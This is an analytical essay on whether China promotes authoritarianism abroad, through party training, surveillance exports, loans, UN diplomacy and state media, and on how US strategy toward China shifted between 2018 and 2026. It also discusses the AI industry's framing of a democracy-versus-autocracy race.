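Under Mao, China gave money, weapons and training to revolutionaries in Asia and Africa. It wound down most of this support after its market reforms began in 1978, and since then it has not put a communist party in power in another country the way Moscow did across Eastern Europe. But a country can promote its political system without coups or invasions. China trains foreign politicians, sells surveillance equipment, lends money to dictators and campaigns for different rules at the United Nations. Any of these could leave other countries governed more like China, or could simply help governments of all kinds resist pressure from abroad.

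### Weiss's thesis

The best-known case that China is mainly protecting itself is *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019), by Jessica Chen Weiss, a China specialist then at Cornell University. She argued that Beijing acts abroad mainly to keep the Communist Party secure at home. In her view, this helps other authoritarian governments and harms free speech in democracies, especially among people of Chinese descent, but Beijing isn't trying to replace democracy with autocracy.

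Weiss also doubted that other countries could copy China. China's growth depended on an enormous internal market, abundant labour and an authoritarian government committed to abandoning central planning. Its political system depends on a party that reaches into every part of society, and on an internal security apparatus that by 2011 cost more than the armed forces.

If Weiss is right, China can be expected to defend other governments against foreign criticism of their human rights records, because the same criticism could be used against Beijing. It can also be expected to work with democracies as readily as with dictatorships, to abandon a dictator when defending him does China more harm than good, and to be most aggressive when its own rule or territory is at stake. A state with a mission to spread its system would instead ask its friends to change how they govern, and would make large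 sacrifices to keep them in power. APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, which presents a later version of Weiss's argument, describes China as assertive about Taiwan but flexible about matters like UN peacekeeping.

### A party school in Tanzania

The Mwalimu Julius Nyerere Leadership School near Dar es Salaam, which opened three years after Weiss's essay, is the hardest case for her thesis. It trains young politicians from the ruling parties of Tanzania, South Africa, Mozambique, Angola, Namibia and Zimbabwe. Each party grew out of a liberation movement and has governed since independence or, in South Africa, since the end of apartheid. China paid the $40 million to build the school. When people attending a workshop there wrote to Xi in 2022, he replied in less than a week, according to FPRI's *Political Training Under the Belt and Road Initiative* (2022).

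Reporters from Axios and the Danish newspaper Politiken visited the school the following year and interviewed people who had attended or observed the training. Their report, the Pulitzer Center's *In Tanzania, Beijing Is Running a Training School for Authoritarianism* (2023), describes Chinese teachers telling African officials that the ruling party should stand above the government and the courts. Opposition parties cannot send anyone to the training. Collin Ngujapeua, a district official in Namibia's ruling party, said that an instructor from Beijing's Central Party School had advised them to settle problems inside the party instead of going to court. He came away wanting party and government to work "hand in hand" in Namibia. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the reporters that China does not seek to export its system, and Xi says the same.

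The embassy's answer is hard to accept as it stands. Placing a party above the law is central to Leninism and has little to do with resisting foreign pressure. It would mainly help a ruling party against judges, journalists and opponents at home.

The African parties approached Beijing about the school rather than having it imposed on them, according to interviews in Tanzania reported in Wurl's *China in the Classroom of an African Cadre School* (2026). They worried that younger members knew little about the liberation struggle and that voters were losing interest in it. The parties run the school, write most of its curriculum and pay about $700 for each participant. China's role has nevertheless grown. Renmin University in Beijing now helps to offer master's and doctoral programmes there, and a research centre on Xi Jinping Thought opened at the school in May 2026. The Chinese side contributed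 21 of the 102 articles Wurl counted in eight issues of the school's magazine. Some Chinese contributors went further than asking foreigners to respect China's choices and presented their country's ideas about democracy as better suited to Africa than Western multiparty systems.

Moscow expected much more obedience from foreign parties than Beijing does, and broke with Yugoslavia's communists when they resisted. Lufunyo Hussein, a Tanzanian public servant who leads sessions at the Nyerere School, told reporters that he liked the idea of fusing party and state, but that Tanzania takes what it wants from several countries. "It's just a menu, a choice," he said. Western governments train African parties too. The International Republican Institute, which receives American government funding, offers training in Tanzania that includes lessons on how to accept losing an election.

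There is little sign yet that the school has changed how these parties behave. South Africa's African National Congress lost its majority in 2024 and formed a coalition with its main rival, which a Leninist party would not do. Tanzania barred its largest opposition party from the 2025 election, but its government had banned opposition rallies for years before the school opened. So far the school has taught one important part of the Chinese system to parties that already wanted to stay in power, but no country has adopted the whole system as a result.

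### Surveillance equipment

American politicians of both parties have described China's surveillance exports as a way of spreading its political system. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens 2020) quotes Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House intelligence committee, as saying in 2019 that the technology lets other countries "emulate Beijing's model of social and political control". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology, and argued that the Chinese Communist Party promotes its methods of digital control.

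Democracies buy cameras from China too, so counting its customers doesn't show whether China favours dictatorships. For a more careful test, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and similar AI between 2008 and 2021. China had made 250 of them and the United States 215. They then compared this trade with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, since an autocracy might buy all kinds of technology from China, not just surveillance AI.

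China was much more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than its other exports would predict, with the probability of a trading link about 22 percentage points higher. American exports showed no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of political unrest, though not in the years just before it. Unrest had no similar effect on their purchases of other advanced technology. Mature democracies were not more likely to buy surveillance AI from China during unrest.

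Beraja and colleagues also found that these purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and other institutions, and they suggest that China may be exporting its surveillance state. That is possible, but a government frightened by protests could both buy cameras and harass the opposition without either causing the other. The timing suggests that buyers seek the equipment when they are in trouble, rather than that Beijing chooses customers it wants to convert. About half of China's deals were with mature democracies.

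How a country uses Chinese surveillance technology after installing it depends on who holds power. Weiss gives the example of Ecuador, which began installing a Chinese-made monitoring system in 2011. After the leadership changed in 2017, the new administration promised to reverse some of its predecessor's autocratic policies and began investigating abuses of the system. Cameras can make a police state cheaper to run, but a country can use them without adopting communist party rule, and they work just as well for a monarchy. Like the lessons at the Nyerere School, they mostly protect rulers from their own citizens. This is compatible with Weiss's thesis, but "outside pressure" is a poor description of opposition from a ruler's own citizens.

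### Loans, trade and friendly governments

China's money might do more than its surveillance cameras to keep autocrats in power. A ruler can use foreign loans to reward generals and businessmen, and can more easily ignore Western sanctions if China is still lending. *China, autocratic patron?* (2015) examined state visits, arms sales, aid and economic ties between 1993 and 2008, and found that they had little effect on how long autocratic regimes lasted. Most of China's big lending came after 2008, though, so the finding may not apply to it.

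*Is Chinese Investment Driving Authoritarianism?* (Loughlin, 2025) compares Cambodia and Malaysia during the first decade of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. When the programme began in 2013, both countries held elections that heavily favoured the ruling party, and both received a great deal of Chinese investment. In Cambodia, the investment strengthened the networks of favours that tied powerful people to the government, and helped the regime through a period of unrest. In Malaysia, it added to public anger about corruption and widened splits within the elite, and the coalition that had governed since independence lost the 2018 election.

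China kept doing business with Malaysia after that election, even though it had removed an authoritarian government friendly to Beijing. Malaysia's new government suspended a railway that a Chinese company was building, and in 2019 the two sides agreed to resume work at about two-thirds of the original price.

Studies of public opinion in Latin America give even less support to the idea that Chinese money spreads autocracy. Freytag, Kautz and Wolf (2024), in *Chinese aid and democratic values in Latin America*, found no negative effect of Chinese aid on attitudes to democracy in 18 countries. Marcela Ibáñez and Alain Schläpfer report a positive effect in *An unexpected boost for democracy*, published in Development and Cooperation. They followed opinion in 940 regions over nearly two decades and compared changes in areas that received a Chinese project with changes in areas that never had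 one. Support for democracy rose after the projects arrived and was still higher ten years later. In electoral autocracies such as Venezuela and Nicaragua, it rose by about five percentage points, and people also lost confidence in the presidency, the courts and the police.

Ibáñez and Schläpfer think that a Chinese bridge or railway leads people to judge the government that invited the builders. They explored this explanation with focus groups in Colombia, a democracy, so it is less certain for the autocracies where the effect on support for democracy was largest. The increased support did not bring democracy to Venezuela or Nicaragua. But if Chinese projects had been winning people over to one-party rule, support for democracy should have fallen.

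### Rules at the United Nations

China's conduct at the United Nations fits Weiss's thesis best. It has often joined Russia in using its Security Council veto to protect authoritarian governments from demands over human rights. But it has also voted for sanctions on Iran and North Korea. In the early 2000s it sold weapons to Sudan during the mass killing in Darfur, but under pressure before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, it persuaded the Sudanese government to accept peacekeepers.

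In 2011 China voted for sanctions on Muammar al-Qaddafi's government in Libya and for referring him to the International Criminal Court. It then chose not to veto the resolution that allowed military intervention, which ended in Qaddafi's overthrow. During the war in Syria, Weiss writes, China reserved its veto for resolutions that it thought could lead to regime change by force.

Chinese diplomats have also tried to change how the UN handles human rights. In 2018 the Human Rights Council adopted a Chinese resolution calling for "mutually beneficial cooperation" on the subject, with only the United States voting against. Critics objected that it emphasised dialogue between governments and contained little about holding them to account. In 2022 the council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang, the region where China had detained as many as a million Uyghurs and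 other Muslims. Elected governments in Indonesia and Senegal voted with China, and India and Brazil abstained.

These efforts fit Tobin's view that the Party sees an order favouring democracy as a threat. The Miller Center's *The Irony of China* says that under that order China once had to choose between democratising and never rising very far, but that the Party avoided the choice. The rules the Party now wants would give protection from outside pressure by making foreign criticism of any government harder, whether or not that government has a ruling party like China's.

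### Does the distinction matter?

Beckley and Brands (2022), in *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, quote Weiss's thesis and reject it. They agree that the Party wants to make the world safe for autocracy, but think this requires it to attack democracy. Popular uprisings spread from country to country, as in Eastern Europe in 1989 and the Arab world in 2011, so Xi believes preventing a revolt elsewhere makes one in China less likely. He also gains when democracies look chaotic, because Chinese people will be less tempted to imitate them. Beckley and Brands call the resulting policy "democracy prevention", a term from the political scientist Jason Brownlee. It includes money, weapons, riot-control gear and propaganda for friendly autocrats.

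A country with defensive motives can still intervene widely. Truman made a defensive case for aiding Greece, and the United States later used the same reasoning to send soldiers to Vietnam. If Xi believes that a revolution anywhere threatens him, he could likewise find a reason to intervene almost anywhere.

Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They say, for example, that China used its position at the head of the UN's civil aviation agency to shield Belarus from censure after Belarus forced down an airliner in 2021 to arrest a dissident. A Chinese official did run the agency's secretariat at the time, but the agency's governing council condemned Belarus in July 2022.

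China made no attempt to save Bashar al-Assad when rebels overthrew him in December 2024, although Xi had welcomed him to China and announced a strategic partnership with Syria fifteen months earlier. The Soviet Union, by contrast, invaded Afghanistan in 1979 to keep a communist government in power. Beijing hasn't done anything comparable to preserve an ally's political system, although it might act differently if the government of North Korea, which borders China, were in danger.

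Beckley and Brands are largely right that China's motive makes little difference to people living under an autocrat. A Tanzanian opposition politician faces the same better-organised ruling party whether Beijing was trying to spread Leninism or make friends. But the motive matters a great deal to a rival government judging how dangerous China is. A state that treats each friendly regime as part of its own cause will take risks to defend it, while one that will deal with whoever wins gives its rivals fewer reasons to fight over third countries. Weiss also warned that treating the competition as an ideological war could turn China into the enemy that many in Washington already believe it is.

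### What Chinese state media sells

China can also try to persuade foreigners directly that its system is better. Many Western writers have assumed this fails, because the propaganda is dull and few people want to live under a dictatorship. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption with an experiment in 19 countries, including Kenya, Peru, Egypt, India, Singapore and Britain.

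One of the researchers described the design in *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (The Diplomat, 2024). The team first analysed more than 20,000 items from Chinese and American government media and chose videos typical of each. They assigned 6,276 people at random to four groups. One group watched two Chinese videos, another watched two American ones, and a third watched one of each. The fourth watched two nature videos, to show what people thought without any political message. Afterwards everyone compared the two countries' political and economic systems.

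*Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) reports that 54 per cent of people who watched Chinese videos preferred China's political model to the American one, compared with 16 per cent of those who watched nature videos. Preference for China's economic model rose from 30 to 58 per cent. The American videos had a much smaller effect, raising support for the American political model by 8 percentage points. Among people who saw one video from each country, 32 per cent preferred China's political model, still twice the share in the nature-video group.

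These figures make the change sound more dramatic than it was. The abstract of *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, as published in the American Journal of Political Science (2025), omits them and reports that the average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Both descriptions can be true, because a small change in opinion is enough to move someone near the middle of a scale to the other side. Mazzocco adds that the United States was already well ahead, so its videos had less room to improve opinion.

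Many respondents also knew very little about China. In the group that saw no political videos, 43 per cent thought China had a democratic political system and 48 per cent thought its citizens had a right to free speech. Some who said they preferred the Chinese system may not have realised it was a dictatorship.

The team asked its questions immediately after the videos, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasted. Experiments on other kinds of political media suggest that such effects last for days. *The Effects of Television News Propaganda* (Pan, Shao and Xu, 2020) found that imitation state news still influenced Chinese viewers after 48 hours. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (Mattingly and Yao) found effects of nationalist videos in China after about a week. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a single short article or clip from American partisan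 media could have an effect for up to a week. It concluded that measuring how the effects of repeated exposure add up would take an unrealistic number of participants, so nobody knows what years of watching Chinese television would do.

Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, tested longer exposure by paying people in Taiwan to read political news from a pro-Beijing media group for two weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Among participants who had not planned to vote for Beijing's preferred candidate, 15.9 per cent moved towards him. Most of the effect came from people with no party loyalty or with friendly views of China, and there were signs that the coverage made sceptics more hostile. The candidate lost by almost 19 points. Taiwan is also a special case, because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and would care who governed it even without an ideological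 motive.

Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, cite earlier research showing that the people most persuaded by CGTN, China's international television channel, are the least likely to choose to watch it. In their own experiment, they built a copy of TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Chinese state media made viewers like China less, while videos by pro-China influencers made them like it more. The most effective influencer videos were generally about how advanced China's economy is.

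Performance was also the main theme of the official videos in the 19-country experiment. The political ones showed China's legislature responding to popular demands and the Party handling the early stages of COVID-19 well, and the economic ones showed falling poverty and new infrastructure. Both kinds presented China as a model for developing countries, so they were promoting a political system. But viewers could find them convincing without accepting a theory of history, as long as they believed the Chinese government was good at its job.

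The Soviet Union also promoted its system by pointing to results. In 1961 its Communist Party promised to overtake the United States in production per person by 1970. But it also told other countries how to get those results, through communist rule, state ownership and central planning. Chinese state media gives foreigners much less instruction on how to copy China, which makes its message easier to accept in countries that would never want a communist party. Relying on results also makes China's appeal depend on its recent record. A few months after the team ran its experiment, protests against the government's COVID-19 lockdowns broke out across China, and the Party abandoned the policy.

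The American videos put much more weight on principle than the Chinese ones. They praised civil liberties and diversity, and made a general case for democracy. The US government came closer than China's to telling foreign viewers how everyone should be governed.

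## Does the United States treat the rivalry as a contest of political systems?

Any praise of democracy that American government media offer foreign viewers is weak evidence of how presidents see China. The official account of the rivalry changed greatly between Donald Trump's first and second terms. In July 2020 his secretary of state said that the free world had to triumph over Chinese tyranny. In January 2026 the Pentagon wrote that it wanted a peace China could accept.

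### From Pence to Biden

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many American leaders hoped that trade would make China freer. In *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, a speech he gave as Trump's vice-president, Pence (2018) said this hope had failed. He described closed churches, a growing surveillance state and as many as a million Uyghurs in camps. But he spent far more of the speech on trade, stolen technology, China's military and its alleged interference in American elections, and he asked Beijing for trade policies that were "free, fair, and reciprocal". He presented repression partly as a warning sign, saying that a country that oppresses its own people rarely stops there. The following week, a fellow of the Hudson Institute, the think tank that had hosted Pence, asked whether "Cold War II" had broken out.

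Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, went much further two years later. In *Communist China and the Free World's Future*, Pompeo (2020) called Xi "a true believer in a bankrupt totalitarian ideology" and said this ideology was behind a desire for Chinese communist dominance worldwide. He said freedom-loving nations "must induce China to change", and that Americans should "engage and empower" the Chinese people, whom he described as completely distinct from the Party. He was confident this would work "because we've done it before".

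This is probably the closest a senior American official has come in recent years to NSC-68, which also called for the rival's system to change and expressed hope that the rival's own people would bring about most of that change. Pompeo listed milder methods: sanctions, naval patrols, the closure of a Chinese consulate and meetings with dissidents. He also acknowledged that China, unlike the Soviet Union, was deeply integrated into the world economy, and in the same speech he took credit for a trade deal with Beijing.

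President Trump may not have agreed with him. ChinaFile's *Three Potential Pitfalls of Trump's Approach to China* (2025) suggests that Trump himself may be the most prominent dissenter from the hawkish view of China. John Bolton, one of his former national security advisers, claimed in a 2020 memoir that Trump had encouraged Xi to go ahead with the camps in Xinjiang. Trump dismissed the book as lies.

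Joe Biden, by contrast, made the contest of systems a theme. At his first news conference as president, in March 2021, he described "a battle between the utility of democracies in the 21st century and autocracies", as The New Daily (2021) reported. He said that Xi and Vladimir Putin both thought democracy could not cope with the complexity of the modern world, and that Americans had "to prove democracy works". So he feared that people would look at China's record and lose faith in elections, whereas NSC-68 had insisted that free societies did not fear a rival's example.

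But Biden did not choose his partners by how they were governed. As he opened his Summit for Democracy, Axios' *Democracy vs. China* (2021) pointed out that he was embracing Indian prime minister Narendra Modi despite India's democratic backsliding, and courting Vietnam and Thailand. Washington was thus seeking help against China from Vietnam, which is also a one-party communist state.

Biden's National Security Strategy of October 2022 was also more careful than his speeches. According to a White House fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project, the most pressing challenge came from "powers that layer authoritarian governance with a revisionist foreign policy". A revisionist power wants to change the international order, so a dictatorship that left the order alone was not the main problem. The strategy said that it was these powers' behaviour that threatened peace, and that America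 did not need to remake other societies in its own image to be safe. It also called for cooperation on shared dangers such as climate change.

### What the 2025 and 2026 strategies dropped

Trump's second administration abandoned the theme of democracy against autocracy. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), released that December, describes Trump's foreign policy as "not grounded in traditional, political ideology". It says the United States wants good relations with other countries and will not push them towards democracy or other social changes that are foreign to their history. It discusses China under the heading "Economics: The Ultimate Stakes". The US complaints there concern subsidies, stolen technology, supply chains, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and propaganda. The stated US aims are balanced trade and enough military strength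 to prevent a war.

Pence had complained that China grew rich without becoming free. The White House later repeated the complaint about wealth but not the one about freedom. It wrote that opening American markets was supposed to bring China into the "rules-based international order", but that China instead "got rich and powerful" and used this to its own advantage.

The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, published its *2026 National Defense Strategy* in January 2026. Parts of it read like a reply to early Cold War policy. NSC-68 had predicted no lasting relief until the Soviet system changed, but the Department of War wrote that its goals in Asia do "not require regime change or some other existential struggle", and that "a decent peace" is possible on terms China can accept. Truman had argued that the loss of freedom in any country endangered the United States, whereas the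 department rejected the idea that a threat to a person on the other side of the world is the same as a threat to an American. In a covering memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called the rules-based order a "cloud-castle" abstraction.

The United States is still preparing for a possible war with China. Bonny Lin and Brian Hart note in CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* that the strategy avoids calling China a strategic competitor and never mentions Taiwan by name. But it calls for a strong defence along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and includes most of the places where China might use force. Lin and Hart also report that American officials had previously given Chinese counterparts similar reassurances about regime change in private. In 2026, these reassurances appeared in a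 public strategy for the first time.

The administration's conduct has mostly matched its words. In 2025 it closed USAID, which had paid for much of America's democracy assistance, and tried to shut down Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, which both broadcast to China. *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports that the administration agreed to sell China an advanced Nvidia chip and removed officials who wanted tighter technology controls. It judges that policy has been moving further towards accommodating Beijing than Nixon's détente did. After American forces seized Venezuela's ruler, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Washington worked with his vice-president instead of putting the democratic opposition in power, which suggests that it was not trying to spread democracy.

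The 2025 strategy is still ideological, but more of its ideology concerns America's friends than China. The White House promised to oppose "elite-driven, anti-democratic restrictions on core liberties" in Europe and other democracies. In the Americas, it said it would reward political parties and movements that share its principles. It also promised to respect "other countries' differing religions, cultures, and governing systems", a phrase that would fit in Xi's speeches about the diversity of civilisations.

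One sentence in the strategy sounds more like Truman. It calls for every country to choose between "an American-led world of sovereign countries and free economies" and a parallel world under the influence of countries far away. But that choice is mainly about whose influence a country is under, while Truman's was about how people were governed. A monarchy with a market economy that bought American technology would qualify for the American-led world.

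### How Chinese analysts read the change

*Trump's U.S.-China Doctrine Shifts From Offense to Defense*, a 2025 commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, describes US policy toward China as having become more defensive. Brookings' *How China reads the 2025 US National Security Strategy* surveys the views of Chinese scholars and policy analysts. They saw a real move from liberal internationalism to "conservative nationalism", with less emphasis on alliances and values. But most thought that dropping the label "strategic competitor" changed the rhetoric more than the substance, and they expected US pressure over technology, trade and supply chains to continue.

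These analysts also doubted that the strategy would last, seeing it as a compromise between security hawks, people focused on industry and trade, and "America First" politicians who want to spend less abroad. They noted that Congress's annual defence legislation still followed a logic of containment, and that American policy "could harden quickly" if a crisis came or the leadership changed its priorities. An American analyst made a similar point in a Carnegie Endowment collection (2026), writing that the White House did not consult widely on the strategy, so the rest of the administration may feel little commitment to it.

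Some Chinese analysts also saw an opportunity. They reasoned that if Washington stops presenting itself as the defender of a world order, governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America may be more willing to listen to China's account of how to develop. American democracy promotion had given those governments an alternative to compare with China's account.

### Is the "Second Cold War" over?

Haiminis and Yeger (2026) offer the boldest interpretation of the new strategies in *The End of the Second Cold War*, an essay in *American Affairs*. They date this second Cold War from about 2011, when the Obama administration announced a "pivot" to Asia, and argue that it is now over. They expect the two countries to go on competing, as great powers usually do, but in their view the belief that the competition is a struggle for existence between democracy and authoritarianism has ended.

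Their main reason is that neither government now has a universalist programme. Trump's movement and Xi's national rejuvenation are, they write, "parallel nationalist programs" concerned with sovereignty, resilience and the strength of the state. They also cite Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Munich, in which he told European leaders that the threat that worried him most came from within. By 2026, they say, Chinese officials could plausibly argue that the danger of "peaceful evolution", the Party's name for Western attempts to change its system gradually from inside, had receded. Fear of such attempts runs throughout Document No. 9.

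The word "parallel" is misleading about timing, because nearly all of the recent change was on the American side. Xi was already promising national rejuvenation in 2012, and the Party had given up exporting revolution decades before that. Haiminis and Yeger also say the conflict began when American officials decided that they had to stop China from dominating Asia in order to keep American primacy, which makes ideology look less central than their conclusion suggests. That motive could easily persist even if American officials stopped talking about democracy, although how much it explains is a separate question.

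Haiminis and Yeger also draw on a podcast in which Kaiser Kuo and Jeremy Goldkorn, two longtime commentators on China, described a "vibe shift" in American attitudes and cited Pew Research Center surveys. Pew found in spring 2025 that 77 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of China, down from 81 per cent a year earlier, the first fall in five years. The proportion who called China an enemy dropped from 42 to 33 per cent, while more than half called it a competitor. Republicans accounted for much of the change, which suggests that some voters were following their president.

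That is a noticeable softening, but more than three-quarters of the public still disliked China. A low opinion of China is also poor evidence of ideological feeling, because people can resent lost jobs, spying or the pandemic without thinking about how China is governed. China also seemed to matter little to voters. It barely figured in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *After two whiplash Trump years, Democrats have two more to get China* (Tatlow, 2026).

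Other writers think the ideological contest continues whatever a president says. Pompeo said in 2020 that the Party had never ignored the differences between the two systems, even when Americans did. Tobin's argument implies the same, since one administration's strategy cannot remove the threat he thinks the Party sees in the international order. The White House also does not control most of the channels that Document No. 9 warned about. The Carnegie Endowment contributor adds that the strategy describes the relationship almost entirely in economic terms, but that Beijing clearly does not see it that way.

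These writers are right that the Party will probably go on fearing the American example. Chinese citizens can compare their system with one that has a free press and contested elections, even if no American official mentions them. But the contest is very lopsided, because in 2026 only the Chinese government was afraid of its own people hearing about the other country's system. In the Cold War, both governments told the rest of the world that their system was its future. In 2026 neither the Chinese nor the American government was saying that as official policy.

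### The AI companies' version

The American AI industry still uses the older language of a contest between political systems. Companies and their supporters argue that democracies must build very powerful AI before China does, because whoever builds it first may gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the Washington Post in July 2024 that the world had to choose between a democratic vision for AI and an authoritarian one, and that there was no third option. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more detailed case that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies should build powerful AI quickly, secure its supply chain and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy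 to promote democracy. Eventually even its strongest opponents might decide to stop competing and accept the same deal. Amodei hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

This plan is closer to early Cold War ideology than the government's own strategies are. It includes a claim that one system is better for everyone and a way to spread that system, and it sorts countries by whether they will join the democratic side.

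The best argument for treating the rivalry as a contest of political systems is that AI could make dictatorship much more stable, by letting a small group watch everyone and replace soldiers and police who might refuse to shoot. This argument does not depend on China wanting to export its system. If it is right, it matters a great deal who controls the most powerful AI systems, and a government that has to face courts and elections is a safer choice than one that does not. But people would also have reason to worry about what a democratic government or a private company might do with the same AI systems, even after winning a race to build them.

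The companies have not always chosen their partners by political system either. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a programme to help countries build "democratic AI", and its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. Two months later Wired published a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would probably seek investment from Gulf states, although this would enrich dictators. Both companies had commercial reasons, just as Biden had strategic ones for courting Vietnam.

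Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, argued in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He also argued that American talk of a race could help to start one. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave had warned in 2018 that such talk is dangerous even when nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and makes other countries look like enemies rather than potential partners in managing the risks.

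The claim about China's intentions may need revising as its companies catch up. The founder of at least one of them, DeepSeek, has said he wants to build AI with human-level general abilities. But a company's ambition is different from a government's crash programme. Even if the Chinese government were racing hard, it might want wealth, security or prestige and have no plan to change how other countries are governed. Calling the AI race a contest between democracy and autocracy assumes a motive that the evidence on China's conduct does not support very well.

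The US government still describes AI as a race, but it no longer emphasizes democracy. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and that year's National Security Strategy calls for American technology and standards in AI to "drive the world forward" as a matter of national interest. Companies that want looser rules or tighter limits on chip exports can still argue that they are defending democracy, but the government they are trying to persuade prefers to talk about winning.

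### What an election could reverse

Several people expect the American framing to change back. RealClearPolitics' *China Is Preparing for the End of Detente* (2026) links to a Foreign Affairs essay by Yun Sun, a specialist on Chinese foreign policy, with the warning that "a hawkish backlash awaits" after Trump. Seth (2026) reported in *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?* that tariffs, export controls and members of Congress were already working against the president's warmer tone. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop 'Constructive Strategic Stability')* (2026) objected to the tone itself, arguing that Trump's team had treated his Beijing summit with Xi as "a bean-counting exercise" when it should have been thinking about a great historic question.

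The Democrats, who won the midterms, have not settled on a view of China. Tatlow describes centrists who regard China as a serious security threat, progressives who want to lower the risk of war, and a small socialist left, some of whose young supporters see China as anti-imperialist. She expects the party's position to depend largely on whether Doshi's ideas or Weiss's prevail. Weiss sees Beijing's aims as much more defensive than Doshi does. Both have worked on China policy in government and could do so again after the 2028 election.

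Every American president from Truman to Reagan opposed the spread of communism, even though their tone also changed. Richard Nixon signed agreements with Moscow in the early 1970s, and Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. Each president also faced a Soviet government that said it was on the winning side of history. Politicians in Washington now have no comparable agreement about whether China's political system is the problem. A conviction that one administration can drop within a year is a weak basis for a worldwide ideological struggle, but it can still frighten the Chinese government while it lasts.

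Chinese leaders therefore have little reason to treat the reassurances of 2026 as permanent. The promise not to seek regime change does not bind whoever takes office in January 2029, and Party officials can still cite Pompeo's speech as evidence that the Americans wanted regime change all along. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) reports that Beijing is concentrating on its long-term strength for competing with the United States rather than seeking breakthroughs with Trump. That approach is sensible because the stated US aim went from changing China's government to living with it in five and a half years, and could change again.

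## How much do power, technology and status explain?

Within a few years, American officials changed how they described the rivalry with China, but they changed how they prepared for it much less, so something other than talk about democracy seems to sustain those preparations. Many scholars think it is power, technology, status or some combination of them. Others argue that governments with such different political systems would fear each other even if they had less to fight over.

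### What each explanation predicts

*The Inevitable Rivalry* (Mearsheimer 2021) makes the purest argument from power. With no authority above them and no way to be sure what others intend, states are safest if they are the strongest in their own region and stop anyone else from dominating theirs. The United States was dominant in its region by about 1900, and it then helped to defeat or contain Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. China now wants the same position in Asia. *Addressing the China Challenge*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, compares states in such theories to billiard balls, which differ in colour but respond alike when hit. Mearsheimer thinks the same pressures would motivate China's leaders "even if it were a democracy", and that communism influenced Soviet foreign policy only at the margins. If he is right, the US–China rivalry closely resembles the Cold War, because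 ideology is not the main cause of either.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, emphasizes the timing of shifts in power. According to power transition theory, a rising state wants more influence as it grows, the leading state fears losing its place, and war becomes more likely as the gap closes. Allison calls this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen such rivalries from the past 500 years. Twelve ended in war, and the Cold War is one of the four that did not.

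Sixteen hand-picked rivalries can't show how often a power rises without alarming other states. Richard Ned Lebow instead collected data on wars since 1648 and found no support for power transition theory. Leading and rising powers in his data fought for standing far more often than for security or wealth. It is also hard to tell whether a power transition is under way. Mearsheimer put China's economy at about 70 per cent of the American one in 2021, compared with a Soviet peak of almost 60 per cent. By 2024 China's economy had slipped below two-thirds of America's at market exchange rates, yet American restrictions on its trade and technology had kept growing.

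Fear can also grow when neither side wants to dominate. In a security dilemma, a state does something to make itself safer, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a crisis simulation he helped organise in the 2010s with American and Chinese participants. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was alarmed because it thought the carrier could now attack from where it was harder for China to hit.

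Realists disagree about how much reassurance would help. If a security dilemma causes much of the trouble, it should help a good deal. Mearsheimer doubts that it can do much, because he thinks the two states want incompatible things. Walt (2025), in *Hedging on Hegemony*, thinks a Chinese bid to dominate Asia would probably fail, so Washington can safely keep its response measured.

Technology makes these fears worse because many of its benefits are relative gains. A sensor that finds submarines is most valuable while the other side lacks it, whereas a new vaccine protects Americans just as well if China has it too. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *To Win the "New Cold War" Forget the "First Cold War"* points out that the Soviet Union never closed the technological gap, so Americans could offset its larger forces with better weapons. China is much closer, and the paper cites an Australian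 study that put China ahead in 37 of 44 important technologies. If technology is the main cause, the contest should be fiercest wherever a lead is narrow and militarily useful, regardless of who governs either country.

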